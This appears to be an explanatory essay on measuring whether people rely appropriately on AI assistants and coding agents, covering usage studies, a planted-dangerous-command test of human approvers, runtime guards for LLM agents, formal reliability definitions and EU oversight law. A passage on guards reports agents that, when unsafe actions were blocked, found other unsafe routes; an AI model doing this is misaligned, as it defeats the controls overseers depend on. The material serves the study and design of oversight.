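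The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers say "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user believed or did afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted and acted on a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs of an action that the user regretted or that didn't fit their values. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since many people would never return to the chat to report a regret.

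More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any scale and missed the rest.

User ratings can't replace the missing ground truth. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who treated a thumbs-up as a sign of good advice would therefore have counted some of these conversations as successes.

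### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, leave better records of what users accept. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to share them. It links each session to the code the programmer finally saved, so the final answer is known. Programmers kept 59.4% of the code that agents wrote. They kept 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, and 55.9% in sessions where both contributed.

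Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the higher figure could mean either that the code was better or that the programmers examined it less. An automatic scanner, which provides some ground truth, found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything and 0.15 in sessions where the agent and the programmer both contributed. This makes better code a less likely explanation, though the two kinds of session may have involved different kinds of software.

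However, in sessions with the most common agent, the programmers interrupted or objected in about half of their turns, and they objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code. The researchers used a language model to identify the objections, choosing the one that agreed best with human experts out of several they compared.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to run a command and reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The approval rate doesn't show how many requests people approve unread, because a user who read every request would also approve 97% if that share of the commands deserved approval.

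Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%, which suggests that people supervise less as they gain experience. But over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%, which suggests that they supervise more. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the agent's work and step in when necessary, but the counts alone can't confirm this.

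### Two users with the same log

Suppose two pharmacists ask an assistant the same question about warfarin, receive the same reply and close the window. Their logs are identical, even though one looks the answer up in a printed handbook before using it and the other uses it straight away.

A monitor calculates its verdict from the log, which is the same for both pharmacists, so it must give them the same verdict. If the requirement is that pharmacists check such answers, that verdict is wrong for one of them. A better algorithm cannot fix this, because observations can show whether a requirement is met only if they differ whenever the correct verdict differs. A monitor that reported a probability could not distinguish the pharmacists either. If a survey found that 70% of pharmacists check such answers, the monitor would have to report 70% for both.

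The same argument applies when the users' initial answers are unknown, even if the truth is known. Suppose both pharmacists act on wrong advice. One had the right answer at first and gave it up, while the other already believed the wrong one. RSR counts the first case as a failure and ignores the second, but the two cases look the same in the log.

People seem to check answers outside the chat. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports a survey in which only 8.5% of participants said they rarely verified a chatbot's answers. One wrote that they usually trusted the replies but always checked them. People may exaggerate how often they check, but the survey is compatible with Biswas and Lin's finding that users don't visibly challenge most replies.

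Survey averages are a poor guide to individuals, though. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended most on their general tendency to check. Knowing who checks wouldn't be enough either, because participants who understood chatbots better were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, even though they didn't check more often.

If the log includes final decisions, the two pharmacists' logs will eventually differ. When the assistant gives a wrong answer, the pharmacist who uses the handbook should reject it and the other will probably accept it. If the assistant is very accurate, the difference could take years to appear.

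### Planting errors

Developers can speed this up by planting errors. They then know the advice is wrong, so they need no other source of ground truth for those cases.

Anthropic did this with permission requests. It hired 1,053 paid testers for what it described as a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure, because no careful reader would have approved these commands.

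The result may not apply exactly to ordinary users. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The test also doesn't measure under-reliance. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the 13.6% is a rate for the group and only weak evidence about any one person.

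Planting errors means deceiving people. Anthropic didn't tell the testers which behaviour it was measuring, though no dangerous command could run. A pharmacist, however, might act on an assistant's planted error before the assistant could correct it. The developer could limit planted errors to training exercises, but people may behave differently there. It could also ask users to agree in advance to occasional tests, which is more honest but may make them more suspicious of good advice.

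Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors didn't reproduce all the features of a language model's natural mistakes. A planted error also doesn't reveal the user's initial answer, so to estimate RSR, the developer would still have to ask for that answer or withhold advice on similar questions.

### Recording more

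Wider logging can distinguish between some users whose chat logs are identical. If the handbook is electronic, the pharmacy can record whether the pharmacist opened it, and the dispensing system can show the final decision. But these records won't show whether the pharmacist understood the page, asked a colleague or remembered the answer from university. Of the 24 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use of AI, 13 happen outside its products, so its logs don't record them.

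Each additional record reveals more about the people involved. Dispensing records contain patients' medical details, and a log of every click would let an employer watch its staff closely. Baumann and colleagues used only sessions that programmers had chosen to publish, and removed names, email addresses and passwords before releasing the data. Their participants were therefore volunteers and early adopters, who may not use agents as other programmers do.

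Protecting privacy can also make the results harder to verify. For its study of agents, Anthropic had Claude classify the sessions so that its staff didn't have to read them, but the staff then couldn't inspect the underlying data for mistakes. If a pharmacy ran the monitor on its own computers and sent the developer only the totals, the developer couldn't check whether the monitor had classified a particular decision correctly.

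## Can the requirement be placed on the assistant instead of the user?

A developer can control and test the assistant directly, but mostly can't do the same with users' opinions and actions. The developer could therefore specify when users may rely on an answer, and check that the assistant meets that specification. For example, the pharmacist's assistant might have to label an answer "confirmed" only if the current handbook confirms it. A program can check whether the assistant follows this rule without data on what the pharmacist thought beforehand or did afterwards.

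Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, work out this idea in detail by defining when an AI system may rely on a message and act on it. In their paper, "reliance" therefore means a step the system takes, such as submitting a form because an earlier check succeeded. Their definitions are also relevant to human reliance because they cover claims that a system gives its user to rely on.

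### A check that goes out of date

In the paper's main example, Oma uses an AI agent to help renew her British passport. She chooses the UK renewal route, the app checks her photograph and form, she confirms the draft, and the agent marks it as ready. Then she edits a required field. The agent's context (the messages selected for its next step) still includes the message that the check succeeded, but that message describes the previous draft.

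The paper's title is the caption of Magritte's painting of a pipe, "this is not a pipe". A message that a draft is ready only represents readiness, as the painting only represents a pipe. An agent that treats the message as the fact itself can make two mistakes. It can claim without support that the new draft is ready, or it can correctly state that the old draft passed and use this to mark the new one as ready. In the second case the claim is true but the step is unjustified, so Alglave and Cousot test claims and steps separately.

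### When a claim is reliable

The test for claims uses three knowledge bases, each made up of facts and rules for drawing conclusions from them:

| Knowledge base | Contents | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | what the application accepts as correct | the actual renewal requirements, and which of them each draft meets |
| Source-derived | what the system has extracted from its sources | official guidance and the results of the photograph and form checks |
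| Effective | the messages in the current context | "the form check passed" |

The universal knowledge base is the ground truth, and the running system doesn't need a copy of it. The other two knowledge bases may be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

A claim is justified, refuted, contradictory or unknown, depending on whether the knowledge base justifies the claim, its negation, both or neither. The claim that the new draft is ready is unknown, because nobody has completed the checks on it. A contradiction can arise even when the facts are consistent. Suppose the app stores a clear, usable scan of the old passport and a blurred, unusable one as the same thumbnail. The system's records then imply that "the scan" is both usable and unusable.

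A claim is reliable if it meets five conditions:

- The message actually asserts the claim.
- The message is justified in the effective knowledge base.
- The claim is justified in the universal knowledge base.
- The source information behind the message is justified in the source-derived knowledge base.
- That information supports this particular claim.

"Justified" here excludes contradictory claims. In the example, the claim that the first draft is ready meets all five conditions, but the claim that the second draft is ready fails because it is unknown in both the universal and the source-derived knowledge bases. A neural network can produce either claim from the same context. Because the test distinguishes between them, it works even if the network's output varies between runs.

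The last condition matters for anything that shortens or merges information. The shared thumbnail shows that the app received a scan but not, by itself, that the digits are readable. A label on an assistant's answer could have the same fault. If "source found" appears both when the assistant has retrieved a handbook page and when it has checked its answer against that page, the pharmacist can't tell which has happened. Alglave and Cousot prove that, for a finite set of rules, there is a single most compact way to merge claims without changing the status of the ones that matter. An algorithm can find it quickly if every rule has at most one premise. With two premises per rule, even deciding whether to merge one pair of claims is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

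### When a step is justified

Before the agent acts, a guard applies five checks to the proposed step. The table shows the results when the agent asks to mark each draft as ready, using the same evidence both times:

| Check | What it requires | First draft | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | the step's own message makes only reliable claims | passes | fails, because nothing shows that the new draft is ready |
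| Required claims | a reliable message supports every claim that the rules demand | passes | fails for the same reason |
| Evidence | no later event has invalidated the evidence | passes | fails, because the edit invalidated the form check |
| Authority | the necessary permission is on record | passes | fails, because Oma hasn't confirmed the new draft |
| Effect | the change is the one requested, and the rules allow it | passes | passes |

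Alglave and Cousot prove that every step the guard lets through obeys the application's policy, given three conditions. The guard must accept only steps that pass all the checks, passing the checks must imply that the policy permits the step, and the records must match what each component actually did. The theorem covers only the system's steps, and the guard can't control what Oma does.

A guard that rejects everything also satisfies this theorem, just as a user who never takes advice satisfies □(relies → likely correct). The assistant therefore needs a second requirement, that the guard doesn't reject steps it should allow. Alglave and Cousot show that the guard meets this requirement exactly when every step the policy permits also passes the checks.

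### What the guard can see

Suppose Oma might edit the form just before the agent marks it as ready, and nothing would record the edit. The agent's request concerns the first draft, so it is acceptable if that draft is still current and unacceptable if Oma has replaced it. The trace and the output of the service that marks drafts as ready are the same in both cases. A guard with only this information has to accept the request in both cases or reject it in both.

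The general theorem is that a guard can be exact, accepting every acceptable step and no others, if and only if any two situations that give it the same input require the same decision. The argument is the same as for the two pharmacists with identical logs, with the guard's input in place of the logs.

When the condition doesn't hold, the best safe guard follows this rule:

accept an observation ⟺ the step passes all the checks in every possible situation that would produce that observation

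This guard never accepts an unacceptable step, but it also rejects some acceptable ones. A developer who isn't sure which situations are possible can safely include too many, though this can only make the guard stricter. In Oma's case, the guard would reject every request to mark the draft as ready. It also couldn't honestly report that the draft had changed, because in one of the two situations the draft hadn't. Adding a service that watches for edits solves both problems, but analyzing the same trace further wouldn't solve either.

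The pharmacist's assistant might give an answer about warfarin that is correct for the medicines on record in the morning but wrong after a doctor adds another at noon. A guard without access to the current list must either withhold the "confirmed" label from every such answer or risk applying it to a wrong one.

Extra observations cost money and may expose private data, so a developer will want as few as possible. Each source of information distinguishes some pairs of acceptable and unacceptable situations, and together the chosen sources must distinguish every pair. It is easy to check whether a given set of sources does this, but deciding whether any set of at most *k* sources does is NP-complete. The problem is equivalent to Set Cover, a standard problem that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. With 20 possible sources, a computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations.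 With 100 there are about 10³⁰, so the developer may have to settle for a set that is adequate but larger than necessary.

### What the developer has to supply

Alglave and Cousot's framework computes what follows from inputs that the application's developer must supply: the domain knowledge, the meaning of each message and the claims it asserts, the claims that each source supports, the rules for selecting context, the permissions and the policy. They state that the framework doesn't verify these inputs, extract meaning from prose or model human reasoning. They encoded the theorems in the proof language Lean and built a software library that runs the checks, but neither can show that the developer entered the passport rules correctly.

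Supplying the inputs is realistic for a passport form, because the rules are published and finite, but harder for drug interactions, because handbooks disagree. The framework allows for such disagreement by accepting a lower and an upper bound on the domain knowledge. A developer could use what two handbooks agree on as the lower bound and everything either one states as the upper bound. The guard would then accept a claim only if both handbooks support it and neither contradicts it. This is safe as long as the truth lies between the bounds, which is not the case if both handbooks are wrong.

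Developers could ask a language model to turn written rules into formal ones, but they would have to check the result. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

The definitions also leave out probability. A claim is either justified or not, so without a supporting source, an answer from the assistant's memory counts the same as a guess, even if such answers are right 95% of the time. This suits questions that a reference work can settle, but the test would reject nearly all diagnoses and forecasts, because even the best available advice on them is only likely to be correct.

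### What guards for AI agents check now

Several research groups have built guards for language-model agents that need far fewer inputs because they check actions instead of the truth of claims. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as requiring a customer-service agent to identify the customer before opening an order. Agent-C records the agent's tool calls (requests to other software), their outputs and the state of the tools. It checks each proposed call against the rules before the call runs, and makes the model generate another if the call would break one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100%.

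ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to intervene before an agent is about to break a rule. One of its examples is a household robot that mustn't leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard learns from past runs how likely the robot is to move from each state to the next, uses this to estimate the probability that it will stay safe, and intervenes when the estimate falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent still completed 80.4% as many tasks as without the monitor.

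Dantas and colleagues conclude from their 38 studies that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They also describe a "verifier tax", seen in one study of agents that carry out transactions. A guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Agent-C doesn't show this effect. It raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed within the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%, perhaps because it steers the model towards a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. The evidence for and against this effect is limited, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

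People may react to a strict guard as those agents did. A pharmacist whose assistant withholds an answer could ask a less careful one.

None of these guards observes whether a user relies on advice appropriately. Agent-C's trace contains the agent's tool calls and the state of its tools, while ProbGuard's model describes the agent and its surroundings. The closest thing to an observation of the user is a record of approval, which a rule might require before a deletion. Such records are rare in the available data. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied five rules of this kind to recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, which contained no approvals. The rules could therefore only flag risky types of action, and they flagged 29.3% of harmless runs as well as 70.1% of successful attacks. Logged approvals would have made the rules more precise, but they wouldn't have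 shown whether the person had read the request.

### Can the assistant's design change how people rely on it?

A developer who can't control users can still influence them, for instance by having the assistant explain its advice, show its uncertainty or make users think before they accept an answer. If a design reliably led to appropriate reliance, the developer could require that design instead of checking users' behavior.

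The evidence doesn't support such a shortcut. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention or condition made reliance more appropriate, five found a negative influence and six found no clear effect. They sort the common ones as follows:

| Influence on appropriate reliance | Interventions and conditions |
|---|---|
| Positive | cognitive forcing, explanations that support deductive reasoning, a second opinion, attention to cognitive effort |
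| None | explanations by example, explanations that point to features of the case, showing the AI's uncertainty |
| Negative | difficult tasks, a poor first impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |

Cognitive forcing means designing the interface to make users think about the problem, for example by giving their own answer first. One study appears in the table twice because its cognitive forcing helped but its explanations by example had no effect. Each entry rests on one to three studies, and effect sizes aren't shown, so the table is better evidence that results vary than that any particular method works. Some entries, such as task difficulty, aren't design choices.

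It is surprising that showing uncertainty had no effect, since a confidence display allowed the rational user in the earlier example to reach 90% accuracy. The display contains useful information, but users still have to act on it. Raees and Papangelis also report that explanations have often increased over-reliance. Checking advice takes effort, which may explain these results. According to their review, people over-rely less when a mistake would matter, as in an email to their boss, than when little depends on the answer, as in judging the mood of a tweet. A display can make checking easier, but it doesn't make the answer more important to the user.

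Measuring only over-reliance can make an intervention look better than it is. The user in the 1,000-decision example accepts 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice when the user and assistant disagree. Suppose a warning lowers both figures by ten percentage points. Over-reliance falls from 40% to 30%, but accuracy also falls, from 83.5% to 82%, because the user rejects 25 more pieces of right advice and only ten more of wrong advice. An intervention that lowered acceptance of wrong advice to 30% but raised acceptance of right advice to 80% would increase accuracy to 87%. The interventions in the 400-person trial described earlier generally worked like the warning.

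### The duty in European law

The European Union's AI Act already places a requirement about over-reliance on the companies that provide AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias, and be able to disregard or override the output.

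This duty does not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act delayed the main requirements for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, which could include an assistant that counted as a medical device, the date is August 2028. The amendments did not change the content of the human-oversight duty. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal commentary, calls them "more cosmetic than real".

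As a specification, the duty is vague. It requires awareness of over-reliance but sets no limit on how often over-reliance may happen, and it doesn't mention under-reliance. On a literal reading, a provider might comply by putting a warning in the manual and an override button on the screen. But awareness has been a weak protection in experiments. Skitka's students had been warned and the Pakistani physicians had been trained, yet wrong advice still led to mistakes in both groups.

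A provider who wanted stronger evidence could run an experiment with the intended users that includes some wrong advice, and report RSR and RAIR with and without the oversight features. If the warning and the display raised RSR without lowering RAIR, the provider could show that these features reduce over-reliance. The provider could also publish the assistant's accuracy at each confidence level, which would give overseers a reason to question particular answers. The Act doesn't explicitly prescribe either step, so regulators might accept less or ask for something else.

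### A contract between assistant and user

Checking the assistant alone is not enough to establish appropriate reliance, because people can misuse a good answer. A pharmacist may apply a confirmed answer to the wrong patient, reject it, or give unconfirmed answers the same weight as confirmed ones. Any claim that the assistant improves decisions therefore depends on an assumption about how people use it, which the developer can state.

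Engineers do this with assume-guarantee contracts, which state an assumption about a component's surroundings and a guarantee that the component must meet as long as the assumption holds. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) apply these contracts to AI agents in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Their monitor reports failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees, which shows whether the agent or its surroundings were at fault.

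Xiao and colleagues don't write contracts about users' reliance, but the form suits it. With the confidence display from the earlier example, which covered 350 disagreements on yes/no questions, a contract could read:

- **Assumption about users:** when they disagree with the assistant, they follow at least 90% of its high-confidence advice and at most 10% of its low-confidence advice.
- **Guarantee about the assistant:** in those disagreements, at least 210 of the 220 pieces of high-confidence advice are right, and at most 40 of the 130 pieces of low-confidence advice are.

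If both parts hold, and the user and the assistant agree on the right answer in the same 600 cases as before, the user will be right in at least 86.5% of the 1,000 decisions. In the worst case the assumption allows, the user rejects 22 pieces of high-confidence advice that are all right and accepts the ten that are wrong, which leaves 188 right answers out of 220. With low-confidence advice, the user accepts 13 pieces that are all wrong and rejects the 40 that are right, which leaves 77 right answers out of 130. The total is 600 + 188 + 77 = 865, more than the 850 the assistant would get right alone.

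The user in the example followed about 76% of the high-confidence advice and 36% of the low-confidence advice, so the assumption fails. The guarantee holds because the confidence labels are accurate enough, so the developer should work on how people use them. If an update made the labels less accurate, the guarantee would fail and the developer would have to fix the assistant.

The guarantee and the assumption need separate tests. The guarantee depends partly on users, because their initial answers determine which advice they disagree with. But people give those answers before they see any advice, so a developer can collect them once and compare each new version's advice with the same set. This takes no new participants, as long as the questions and the kind of user stay the same. Testing the assumption requires an experiment in which people see the advice, or a statistical monitor if the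 logs are good enough. The developer has to repeat this test after an update.

An assistant can also meet its contract, however bad its advice, because its users never behave as the contract assumes. Xiao and colleagues check that a contract's assumption can be met, but real users may still never meet it. A developer who publishes such a contract should therefore also publish how often users met the assumption.

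How long a contract lasts also matters. Suppose the assumption is that the pharmacist always opens the cited page before accepting a high-stakes answer, and the guarantee is that the page always supports the answer. Under Xiao and colleagues' rules for evaluating a completed session, a failed assumption takes precedence over a broken guarantee. If the contract covered a whole day, one unopened page in the afternoon would excuse every wrong citation since the morning. With a separate contract for each question, a pharmacist's lapse would excuse the assistant only for the answer the pharmacist failed to check.
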